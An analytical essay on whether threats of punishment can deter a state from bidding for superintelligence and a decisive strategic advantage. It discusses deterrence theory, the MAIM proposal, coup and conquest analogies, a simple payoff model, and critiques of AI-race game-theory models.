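# Why threats of punishment weaken once a rival gains a decisive AI advantage

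## Deterrence, punishment and a bid for superintelligence

Deterrence is the use of threats to discourage an act. It leaves a rival physically free to act but tries to change what the rival expects to follow. Lawrence Freedman (2021), in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, describes the simplest version as one side persuading the other that it will probably lose more than it gains by taking a step. Freedman traces the idea to criminology and to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who assumed that criminals calculate well enough for the prospect of punishment to deter them. Nuclear weapons later made deterrence the central idea of Western strategy. Strategists now ask whether it could also restrain a state that tries to build AI far more capable than people and use it to dominate everyone else. Rivals could threaten to punish such a state afterwards, but if it succeeded,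 it might be too powerful for anyone to punish.

### What a threat needs

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a seven-item checklist for deterrence. Three items concern the line that the rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to complete the unwanted act without crossing it, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and explain where it is. Two more items concern the response: the state must have the means to carry out its threat and the will to do so despite the consequences for itself. The threatened punishment must also outweigh the rival's net gain, and the rival must respond to incentives, which requires much less than perfect rationality.

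MIRI uses Taiwan as an example. The United States wants to deter China from invading, and its red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which would be hard to miss. The threat includes severe economic measures and possible military intervention. The United States keeps its formal policy ambiguous, so China has to judge whether the United States could respond, whether it would accept the losses, and whether the damage to China would outweigh the value of holding the island.

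A threat is credible when the state it targets, in this case China, believes that the punisher is both able and willing to carry it out. Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), a RAND Corporation survey of the research, treats the would-be aggressor's perceptions as the variable that matters most. Japan's leaders in 1941 convinced themselves that they could win a war against the United States, and American strength did not deter them. By the same logic, a state that wrongly believes it is safe from retaliation is as hard to deter as one that is safe.

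Mazarr also argues that the threatened punishment has to depend on what the rival does, since a state that expects sanctions whatever happens has no reason to hold back. He adds that leaders usually compare an act with their other options, so a government that expects ruin if it does nothing will take risks that a contented one would refuse. MIRI sees this as a serious problem for AI deterrence, because a government may believe that if it doesn't get superintelligence first, it will have to live under a rival that does.

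### Denial and punishment

Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates deterrence by denial with a driver who fits an anti-theft device and leaves nothing valuable on the seats. The thief expects to fail, or to find nothing worth having, and tries another car. A law that sends car thieves to prison deters by punishment, because a thief who may well get the car still has to consider the risk of arrest afterwards.

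The same distinction applies to deterring an invasion of Taiwan. Weapons that would let the island's forces sink an invasion fleet deter by denial, because they make the invasion likely to fail. A threat to cut China off from foreign markets deters by punishment, because losing those markets would hurt China even if it held the island. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening harm that would leave the actor worse off even if the act succeeded. It rests on the usually unstated assumption that the actor can still be hurt after succeeding. A car thief does not gain power over the courts by stealing a car, and China would not escape its dependence on trade by taking Taiwan.

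Mazarr reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable than punishment. An invader can see the troops in its path, but punishment depends on a later decision, when the punisher may have good reasons not to act. The aggressor can anticipate this. States rely on punishment mostly when they cannot deny an attacker success. For much of the Cold War, NATO faced larger conventional armies in Europe and relied on America's readiness to start a nuclear war. A state that trails in AI and cannot stop its rival's project would be in a similar position, able to do little except threaten to punish the rival afterward.

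The idea that an aggressor might destroy the means of punishing it is old. Freedman recounts that in the mid-1950s, analysts at RAND showed that a well-designed attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons might leave it unable to retaliate. An attack meant to destroy all of those weapons before they can be used is called a disarming strike. The superpowers had time to protect their ability to launch a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. They did so largely by putting missiles on submarines that an enemy could not easily find.

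### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is roughly the definition in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

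A bid is a state's attempt to get superintelligence first and use it to dominate its rivals. Treating states as the actors is a simplification, since private companies build the leading systems in the United States. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give reasons to think this simplification does little harm: the government can buy strategic capabilities from companies, it may develop closer ties with them, and foreign governments may assume such ties whether or not they exist. It is less clear how close any state is to making a full bid. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

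A state that makes a bid is seeking a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against any rival and to keep that position. Many writers call this a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase that pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The winner is a state whose bid has succeeded.

Authors differ over how much safety from punishment a decisive advantage implies. Patell and Guest hold that a state has no decisive advantage until it has reduced the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly think that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Under these definitions, a winner is safe from the worst punishment by definition,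 and the remaining question is whether any state could win. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines the term more loosely in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, as a negligible chance of failing to achieve one's aims against any adversary. Achieving them at negligible cost requires what Delaney calls an "overwhelming" advantage. A state could therefore have a decisive advantage in Delaney's sense and still lose cities to warheads it had failed to destroy. The looser definition is useful because it leaves open the disputed question of how badly anyone could still hurt a winner.

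The usual argument that a lead of a few months could become decisive starts from the fact that AI research is cognitive work. While people do that work on both sides, a follower may stay roughly a few months behind indefinitely. Once the leader's AI can do the research, the leader moves faster than the follower during those months, uses the time gained to build better AI, and then moves faster still. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could also improve the chips it runs on and the means of mass-producing them, and they think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this loop. Delaney expects the loop to produce large further gains, because chip production and algorithms can both still improve by many orders of magnitude. Meanwhile, the leader could interfere with the follower's projects and turn its lead into economic, then industrial, and eventually military superiority.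 Sceptics reply that even the best ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and the evidence on pace is contested.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, criticise the assumption that some particular level of capability must give its owner power over everyone one level below. A decisive advantage may instead depend on being far ahead, and a well-resourced state might stay close by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Delaney agrees that reaching superintelligence a week early would not automatically bring supremacy, but adds that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even with the same models.

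### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known proposal for deterring bids. They called their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could devastate the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, states deter bids by threatening to sabotage the AI projects behind them. The threatened measures escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Most of these measures are denial, since wrecking a data center makes a bid more likely to fail. MIRI points out that the broader hostilities amount to punishment. It also expects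 sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, in which case MAIM would have to rely on threats of punishment to have much force. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the scheme against its critics.

### Three moments at which a cost can fall

A state can punish a rival's bid for superintelligence while the project is under way, after it has failed, or after it has succeeded. The punisher's position is very different in each case.

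Until a bidder achieves superintelligence, its rivals can hurt it roughly as much as they could before the project began. It can also still stop, so they can offer to lift the pressure if it does. Punishment and denial are often hard to tell apart at this stage, because export controls on chips or an attack on a power station would harm the bidder and also make its project less likely to succeed.

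A state whose bid for superintelligence fails has spent a great deal and gained little power over its rivals, so a rival's threat to punish it at that point is about as credible as any other threat between the two states. But the threat has limited deterrent effect because it only makes failure worse, which will worry a government that thinks failure is likely but not one that is confident of success. Once the project has started, the threat may even backfire by giving the bidder another reason to make sure it wins.

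Once a bid for superintelligence succeeds, a state that wants to punish it must act against a rival that already has the advantage. Freedman observes that deterrence becomes irrelevant once a state needs to recover a lost position, and that the side that has gained may now be the one deterring, in defence of a new status quo. This can happen after any conquest, but superintelligence may also give the winner the means to resist punishment, such as missile defences, an economy that can do without foreign trade, or enough wealth to buy off states that would otherwise join in. If a decisive advantage depends on the size of the gap between rivals, no single day marks success, so a state that waits for proof that its rival has won may find that its own weapons stopped being useful some time before.

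A threat of punishment, in the strict sense, promises to leave a rival worse off even if its bid for superintelligence succeeds. The threat therefore has to work even after the rival has gained a decisive advantage. How well can it deter the bid if the punisher can carry it out only then?

On one view, the threat of punishment does little to deter a bid for superintelligence, because success removes the punisher's means of carrying it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument using game theory. In a nuclear standoff, a state that strikes first has to fear a second strike. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, a leader whose AI does what the leader intends dominates the follower in every domain, so no credible second strike exists. Delaney expects the normal mechanisms of international pressure to stop applying to a state with a decisive advantage.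 AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then quickly build what a disarming strike requires, while weaker states struggled to build countermeasures.

The other answer is that progress will be too gradual for that, and rivals will maintain their means of punishment along the way. This depends on adaptation time, meaning how long a threatened state needs to restore its ability to retaliate after a rival's advance. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Katzke and Futerman allow that if AI spread through economies as gradually as the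 technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence remains a key check on what technologically powerful states can impose on others. The published summary of the conversation includes the concession that a very rapid rise in AI capability could shrink the time rivals have to adapt.

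*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the same disagreement as two limiting cases. In one, AI improves gradually as states put more resources into it. In the other, it improves abruptly, and a small lead could be decisive. The paper adds that beliefs about the pace of improvement also affect states' decisions. A state that thinks it has time to respond is less likely to strike early, while one that fears an opponent will soon gain an advantage may find preventive war attractive.

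## Threats against an outcome that removes the power to punish

The argument that a successful bid cancels the threat of punishment has four steps:

1. To punish a rival after its bid has succeeded, a punisher needs means that survive the success.
2. A decisive advantage lets the winner destroy those means, block them, absorb the harm they do, or buy off the states that hold them.
3. The bidder foresees this when it decides whether to make the bid.
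4. So the threat of punishment after success does not enter the bidder's calculation.

The first three steps are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. Writers on AI often don't separate them. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues in two sentences that the first state to reach AGI gets a monopoly of almost unlimited length, that this is fatal for the loser, and that the logic of mutual assured destruction therefore dissolves. This section considers the premises separately because they depend on different kinds of evidence and some are much weaker than others.

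### What each premise depends on

Premise 1 is close to a truism. Checking it means listing what a punisher has (warheads, markets, allies, hackers) and asking which of them would still work the day after the rival succeeds. That list may be longer than it looks, because a government could arrange for an ally or an automatic system to retaliate after its own defeat. The rival therefore has to consider everything that could still hurt it, no matter who controls those means.

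The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Its four verbs (destroy, block, absorb and buy off) describe different abilities, which different experts would have to judge. Engineers and military planners could assess whether a winner could destroy or block a rival's missiles. Whether it could absorb an embargo depends on what its economy still imports, and whether it could absorb the loss of a city depends on what its leaders would accept. Whether it could buy off punishers is a political question, which the record of past sanctions can help answer. The premise also has to hold for every serious means of punishment at once. A winner that could stop every missile but still bought essential machinery abroad would remain vulnerable to an embargo. If the embargo hurt enough to outweigh the prize, premise 2 would be false.

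Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the evidence about what one could do is indirect. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that if writers may credit AI with any power that physics allows, the possible threats are endless and no policy protects against them. He prefers to ask instead what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. That seems the better method because engineers can check the answers, although it will miss any weapon that Fearon has not imagined. Formal models do not settle the question either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no second strike in the race to AGI because it assumes that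 the follower's share of the prize is close to zero, which is roughly the same as assuming premise 2.

Premise 3 concerns what the bidder believes, and the evidence for it comes from leaders' statements, their intelligence services' reports and the assumptions in their war plans. Mistaken confidence can make a threat fail, as it did with Japan in 1941, but mistaken doubt can lead a bidder to give up a bid it could have won safely. Fearon doubts that any government could be confident in a disarming strike, because it would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. He does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its probability of success. However, a bidder can build the AI first, find out what it makes possible, and only then decide whether to move against its rivals.

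The conclusion applies only to punishment after a bid succeeds, so a threat to punish a failed bid deters as much as it did before. The conclusion also follows only if the bidder treats a very unlikely punishment as no punishment at all.

### Treason and conquest

This reasoning also applies outside AI. For centuries, laws against treason have threatened a punishment that the state can carry out if a plot fails, but not while successful plotters hold power. In February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led armed civil guards into the Spanish parliament. The coup collapsed the next day, and a court later sentenced him to thirty years in prison. In April 1967, a group of Greek colonels seized power and kept it. Their coup was also a crime under Greek law, but the colonels now commanded the police and chose the ministers, so no prosecutor could bring them to trial while they ruled.

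The penalty for treason falls on plotters who fail. It should frighten an officer who expects to fail, but one who is sure of winning has no reason to care whether the penalty is ten years in prison or death. John Harington, a courtier of Elizabeth I, wrote in a couplet that treason never prospers, because once it prospers nobody dares to call it treason. Governments that fear coups seem to understand this, since they also rely on denial, surrounding themselves with loyal guards and setting rival security services to watch each other.

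Conquest is similar. Suppose a small country with no nuclear weapons and no allies warns a larger neighbour that it will close its ports to the neighbour's ships if the neighbour invades and wins. The threat is empty because the neighbour would run the ports after the conquest, and the neighbour can see this in advance. The small country can still threaten to make the invasion itself bloody, and that may well deter the neighbour, since the small country would inflict those losses before the conquest was complete.

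A US threat to sanction China for invading Taiwan would be an ordinary threat by comparison. Premise 2 fails in that case, because taking the island would not give China control over the US Treasury, the dollar or the American market. The United States could still impose the sanctions after an invasion, though it might decide that they cost too much.

Fearon, following the economist Thomas Schelling, holds that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a weak state without a powerful ally was close to helpless against a determined great power. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, because it could lose every battle and still destroy cities. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive are in effect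 predicting that it would make nuclear powers as vulnerable as those weak states were. Hendrycks and Khoja predict something like this in AI Frontiers. They regard most past gaps in military capability as harmful but bearable, and think a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. An article from LawAI, a research institute, argues that the most important question about the AGI race is whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, the article says, the winner will not rule the world, but if AGI undermines it, the danger is grave whoever wins.

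### Losing the means and losing the motive

A punisher may fail to act because it has lost the means to punish, as Greek prosecutors had under the colonels' junta, or because it still has the means but no longer gains anything by using them.

Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, how a punisher can lose the motive to punish. Some threats only announce what a state would want to do anyway, such as fighting back when attacked. Others are threats the threatener would never want to carry out, such as a driver's threat to hit any car that does not give way. If the other car keeps coming, the threat has failed, and a collision would only add damage. Schelling observes that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, though they may not manage it.

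Suppose a state has lost the race to superintelligence but still has one missile submarine at sea. Its government had threatened to destroy the winner's cities and still can. Unless the strike would also undo the winner's advantage, it would achieve nothing except revenge, and the winner could destroy the loser's cities in reply. The threat was worth making before the winner's bid for superintelligence, but afterwards the sensible course is to drop it, and a bidder who thinks ahead will expect that. The German economist Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a formal test, which works backwards from the end of a game and rejects any plan that relies on a threat the player would not carry out when the time came.

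Sanctions over Taiwan would face some of the same difficulty, since they would hurt American firms and could not by themselves return the island. Such threats remain credible mostly because of reputation. Schelling points out that a state can justify carrying out a threat that also hurts itself, because doing so makes its future threats more believable. He notes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company will have to deal with later accidents too. A United States that punished China would likewise be trying to deter other possible invaders.

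But Schelling adds that reputation gives a reason to punish only if there is continuity between the present dispute and later ones. A decisive advantage would break that continuity. A winner that keeps its position for good leaves the loser few later contests in which a reputation for toughness would help, so this motive is weakest when the loser most needs one. The loser might still want to impress other states, but they would matter much less to its future than the winner would.

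*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four other ways to make a costly threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational or actually being so. Forfeits look unpromising against a winner with a decisive advantage, because somebody has to collect them and the winner would have power over the collector too. If a government pledges its gold reserves to a neutral bank as a guarantee that it will retaliate, the winner can tell the bank to give the gold back. An irrevocable commitment works better, provided that neither the punisher nor the winner can interfere with the mechanism that carries it out.

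Losing the means to punish and losing the motive require different remedies. A state that fears losing its weapons can hide them or build more, but resolve can't replace them. A state that fears its own government would back down has to commit in advance to punishing, since more weapons would help little. But losing most of the means can also destroy the motive. A punisher left with three warheads out of three hundred could still do terrible harm, but the winner might be able to do a hundred times as much in return, which makes using the three much harder to justify.

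### Objections

Success is rarely total and often does not last, which is a problem for premise 2. The Greek colonels took power in a coup in 1967 but fell in 1974, and a court convicted their leaders of high treason the following year. Delaney thinks that an attempt to disable a rival's whole nuclear arsenal would be unlikely to succeed completely, and might leave dozens of warheads that the rival would probably launch. Fearon argues that a cyberattack on a nuclear command system would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. One could reply that the colonels never had a decisive advantage, since they could not keep their position, but then it is doubtful whether any bid could produce one.

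A beaten punisher might also retaliate out of anger, or because its officers consider it their duty. This possibility weakens the claim that a winner could buy off its punishers, and more generally the assumption that a punisher with nothing to gain will not act. It does not affect premise 1, or the parts of premise 2 about destroying and blocking, because a state whose missiles no longer work cannot use them to retaliate, whatever its motives. Schelling allows that a threatener might pretend to have a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the harm to itself, but he suspects this is easiest for people who really are vengeful. Fearon gives a reason to expect strong resolve from a state in danger of subjugation. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger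 one. Kim Jong Un, for example, plausibly cares more about keeping power than any other government cares about removing him.

However, how much a loser has left to lose depends largely on the winner. The loser has good reasons not to fire if the winner will leave its people alive, its borders unchanged and perhaps even its government in office, but it has to believe the offer. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards. He raises the possibility of a rule built into American AI models that forbids them to help overthrow foreign governments, but he thinks Washington may not want to restrict itself that much. So the winner also has a credibility problem, and a loser that expects no mercy has less reason to hold back. The objection that a loser might fire out of anger or duty is therefore more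 serious when the winner looks ruthless.

Another objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a punishment only has to be possible to deter. Schelling describes a climber who is roped to an adversary and wants to frighten him into giving way. A threat to jump is hard to believe, because the jump would kill them both. Moving closer to the edge is a more believable threat, because the climber might slip. In a version of the story published by History News Network, a prize goes to whichever of the two does not give in. Nobody would believe a threat to go over the cliff, but a threat to take a 60 percent chance of going over might work. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance, and he calls its use against a rival state brinkmanship.

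The chance of retaliation has to be real. If a government says that it may or may not retaliate, depending on how it feels at the time, its rival can guess that it will prefer not to. Schelling thinks the risk becomes convincing when the government does not fully control what happens. In a crisis, decisions depend on who is present, on what authority leaders have delegated, and on warnings that may be false. A state that believed its arsenal was about to become useless would be in this kind of crisis, so its rival might be unable to rule out retaliation even if retaliation would be pointless.

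The risk of an accidental launch can deter a rival even when its victim would have no motive to retaliate, but only if the victim's missiles could get through. A rival that can intercept every missile can also intercept those launched by mistake. However, the rival may be unsure whether its defences work, and that uncertainty can also deter it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a similar idea in a proposal to make AI developers legally liable for disasters. No court could enforce a judgment after a catastrophe that ended civilisation. According to the paper, liability would still deter developers because they cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be that large or small enough for courts to survive. A rival that cannot tell whether its victory will be complete is in a similar position, which is in tension with the same paper's claim that a race to AGI has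 no credible second strike.

Delaney gives a more familiar example of deterrence by uncertainty. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. The example shows that doubt can deter, but NATO would survive that encounter, so it does not show that doubt can deter a state whose victory would disarm its opponent.

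Brinkmanship is also limited by timing, because the danger has to build up while the rival's project is still running. It works by raising a risk that the other side can still reduce by giving way. Once the bid has succeeded, the winner has little reason to give way, and the punisher must again decide whether to carry out a pointless threat. Rendall and colleagues think that before the bid succeeds, states might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

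How much weight a government seeking a decisive advantage gives to possible punishment also depends on its attitude to risk. MIRI notes that governments are often risk-averse, and that a large enough chance of failure may deter one even when the expected value favours going ahead. It also warns that deep uncertainty can lead a government to assume the worst about its rivals and take risks early.

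## Calculating when a threat of punishment stops deterring

A threat can lose most of its deterrent effect well before it becomes impossible to carry out. How much it loses depends on how likely the rival's bid for a decisive advantage is to succeed, and how likely the rival is to be punished if it does. The small model below, made for this report, illustrates the relationship with arbitrary numbers.

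### The bidder's choice

Suppose a state is deciding whether to make a bid that would succeed with probability p, and success would be worth G. Rivals threaten a punishment that would reduce the state's payoff by C. The state would suffer this punishment with probability s if the bid succeeds and with probability f if it fails. If the state makes no bid, it keeps the status quo, which has a payoff of zero.

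The bid brings an expected gain of pG and an expected punishment of (ps + (1 − p)f)C. The threat deters the bid if the expected punishment is larger, which means that

C > pG / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Anything a winner might do to escape punishment, including absorbing the harm, enters the calculation as a change in s. An embargo that takes effect with probability 0.9 but hurts the winner only a ninth as much has the same expected harm as a full-strength embargo that takes effect with probability 0.1.

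Let G be 100 and f be 0.9, so that rivals can almost certainly punish a failed bid. The table gives the punishment they would need to threaten.

| Chance that the bid succeeds (p) | Punishment usually reaches a winner (s = 0.9) | Punishment seldom reaches a winner (s = 0.1) | Punishment never reaches a winner (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 100 | 111 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
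| 0.99 | 110 | 917 | 11,000 |

A bidder with one chance in ten hardly cares whether punishment can reach winners, because it does not expect to win. For a bidder with an even chance, losing the ability to punish winners doubles the necessary threat, from 56 to 111. Without that ability, deterring a bidder that is 90 percent sure of success takes a punishment ten times as large as the prize. Few threats short of nuclear retaliation could plausibly do a state that much harm, relative to what dominance is worth to it. So rivals that can punish only failed bids may still deter a doubtful government, but they can do little to deter a confident one.

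When s is zero, the necessary punishment is proportional to the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which rise without limit as the bidder becomes surer of winning. If s is above zero, meaning there is some chance of punishing a winner, the necessary punishment cannot exceed G/s. That limit is 1,000 when s is 0.1 and 10,000 when s is 0.01. A few weapons that might get through could therefore matter a great deal, provided they did enough harm.

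In practice p and s would probably move together, because a technical lead both makes a bid more likely to succeed and helps the winner block retaliation. If a state went from an even chance and no special protection to a 90 percent chance and complete protection, the punishment needed to deter it would rise from 56 to 1,000, while its rivals' means of punishment would not have grown.

The model makes the threat look more effective in one respect, because it assumes that the bidder chooses before knowing whether the bid will succeed. A state that builds the AI first may know much more. In an extreme case, the state is equally likely to discover that it is certain to win or certain to lose. If it learns this before bidding, it never makes a bid that fails, so threats against failed bids have no effect. With s at 0.1, the necessary punishment is then 1,000 instead of 100. Fearon's doubts about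 disarming strikes, by contrast, suggest that threats may keep working, because a government may never be confident enough to reach the bottom rows of the table.

### When holding back is also dangerous

The status quo is worth less than zero if a rival may win while the government holds back. Let q be the chance of that, and L the loss it would bring. Suppose also that a failed bid leaves the rival's chance unchanged. A successful bid then gains G and removes an expected loss of qL, so the condition becomes

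C > p(G + qL) / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If q is 0.5 and L is 100, every figure in the table rises by half, so 56 becomes 83 and 1,000 becomes 1,500. If the government is sure that its rival would win, and believes losing would be three times as bad as winning would be good, every figure is four times its value in the table.

Governments may find q very hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments looking at the same evidence could each conclude that the other was about to pull ahead. Political leaders also talk as though both G and L were large, as in President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

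But the punisher has some influence over q. If it is racing too, its threat has to outweigh the fear that its own project creates. If it stopped and could prove it, q would fall, and the same threat would deter more. In the example with q at 0.5, lowering q to zero reduces the necessary punishment by a third.

### Tan's race model

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, reaches a more sweeping conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first posted December 2025, revised May 2026). In his model of a race to AGI, the size of the possible disaster has no effect on when states deploy.

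Tan starts from a nuclear standoff. A state considering a first strike would have to spend I on it. With probability π the strike disarms the enemy and the attacker gains V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage D. A state that does not attack survives and gets about zero. A strike is worthwhile only if the gain is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

This threshold rises with D, so more destructive retaliation makes an attack less attractive.

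In the race, V is the value of AGI and I is the cost of developing it. The probability π now refers to alignment, meaning that the AGI does what its developer intends. If it doesn't, a disaster costs both states D. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels when Tan sets them equal. The trigger for deployment is

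I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If I is 1, π is 0.5, S is zero and D is 100, a state needs a gain of 102 to launch a nuclear first strike, while a state in the race deploys once AGI is worth 2. Raising D to 1,000 raises the nuclear threshold to 1,002 but leaves the deployment threshold at 2.

Tan calls the range between those thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose AGI is worth 50 and D is 100. The leader's expected payoff is −26 and the follower's is −50, so each state would rather lead. Tan shows that giving the follower a larger share raises the trigger. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Tan's version of the argument for a general audience, concludes that deterrence cannot stop the race and that believing otherwise is a "comforting delusion".

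The equations do not support that conclusion about threats of punishment. In the nuclear case, D is retaliation, which an enemy inflicts on purpose and a state can avoid by not attacking, whereas in the race D is an accident that hits both states. Tan finds that a shared risk of accident may fail to restrain racers. The race includes no threat of retaliation, so it cannot show whether one would work.

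To add a threat of punishment, suppose the follower can retaliate against a successful leader, doing damage R with probability s. With S at zero, the trigger becomes I/π + sR. If R is 500 and s is 0.1, the trigger rises from 2 to 52. The accident still cancels out, but the retaliation does not, because it falls on the leader alone. The trigger returns to 2 only when s is zero.

Tan sets S close to zero, which assumes there is no such retaliation. But S is the follower's share of the value of AGI, and a state with no share of that value could still have working missiles.

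Tan's nuclear case is also less reassuring than it looks. If I is zero, its threshold is the same as in the illustrative model with s at zero and f at 1. In Tan's case too, an attacker that disarms its enemy escapes punishment, so the threat works only because the strike may fail. As π approaches 1, the threshold falls to I, however destructive the enemy's weapons are. Nuclear deterrence in this form is therefore as weak against a confident attacker as a threat to punish only failed bids.

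The cancellation is also fragile, because D drops out only when both states' AGI are exactly equally likely to go wrong. Tan finds that if a government thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, a worse disaster makes that government deploy sooner. If it thinks its own AGI would be less safe, a worse disaster makes it more cautious. For example, if a government gives its own AGI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's a 60 percent chance, the trigger rises from 22 when D is 100 to 202 when D is 1,000.

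The most important assumption is that a state in the race cannot reduce the risk of disaster by waiting, because its rival will deploy with the same risk. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. If both states could hold back, however, each would get zero, which is much better than −26.

### Models in which restraint can be rational

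*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes the rival's restraint among the possible outcomes. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

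When the rival accelerates, a country pays c whatever it does. The cost cancels, as in Tan's model, and accelerating is always the better choice. When the rival keeps to the baseline, c arises only if the country itself accelerates, which is then worthwhile only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is zero and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates against a careful rival then gains 30. If c is below 30, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is above 30, it is stable for both countries to accelerate or for both to hold back, and both prefer holding back. The problem is then whether each can trust the other to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* had already described the race as this kind of trust dilemma.

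Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the choice repeats until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, as long as careful development yields better results in the meantime. That suggests cooperation would become harder as AGI drew near, which is the stage Tan's model describes.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents a simpler version in which states either build superintelligence or pause. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to make a mutual pause stable. That figure does not depend on how bad losing would be, since a state cannot lose to a rival that has paused. This fits the role of q in the illustrative model, where the fear of losing raises the necessary punishment only to the extent that the state expects its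 rival to win.

In these models, mutual restraint removes the danger. A state can also reduce the danger by restraining itself, even without its rival's help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

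Pausing alone can be rational because the state that pauses still has about an 18 percent chance of winning, and its win would be safe. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent, whereas stepping aside in Tan's model leaves the risk unchanged. The threshold of 8.9 deserves some scepticism, because a state that can pause and still win is closer to developing AI carefully than to observing a moratorium. A real halt would presumably eliminate most of that 18 percent chance. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a moratorium is currently limited, but they expect it to grow as governments take the risk more seriously.

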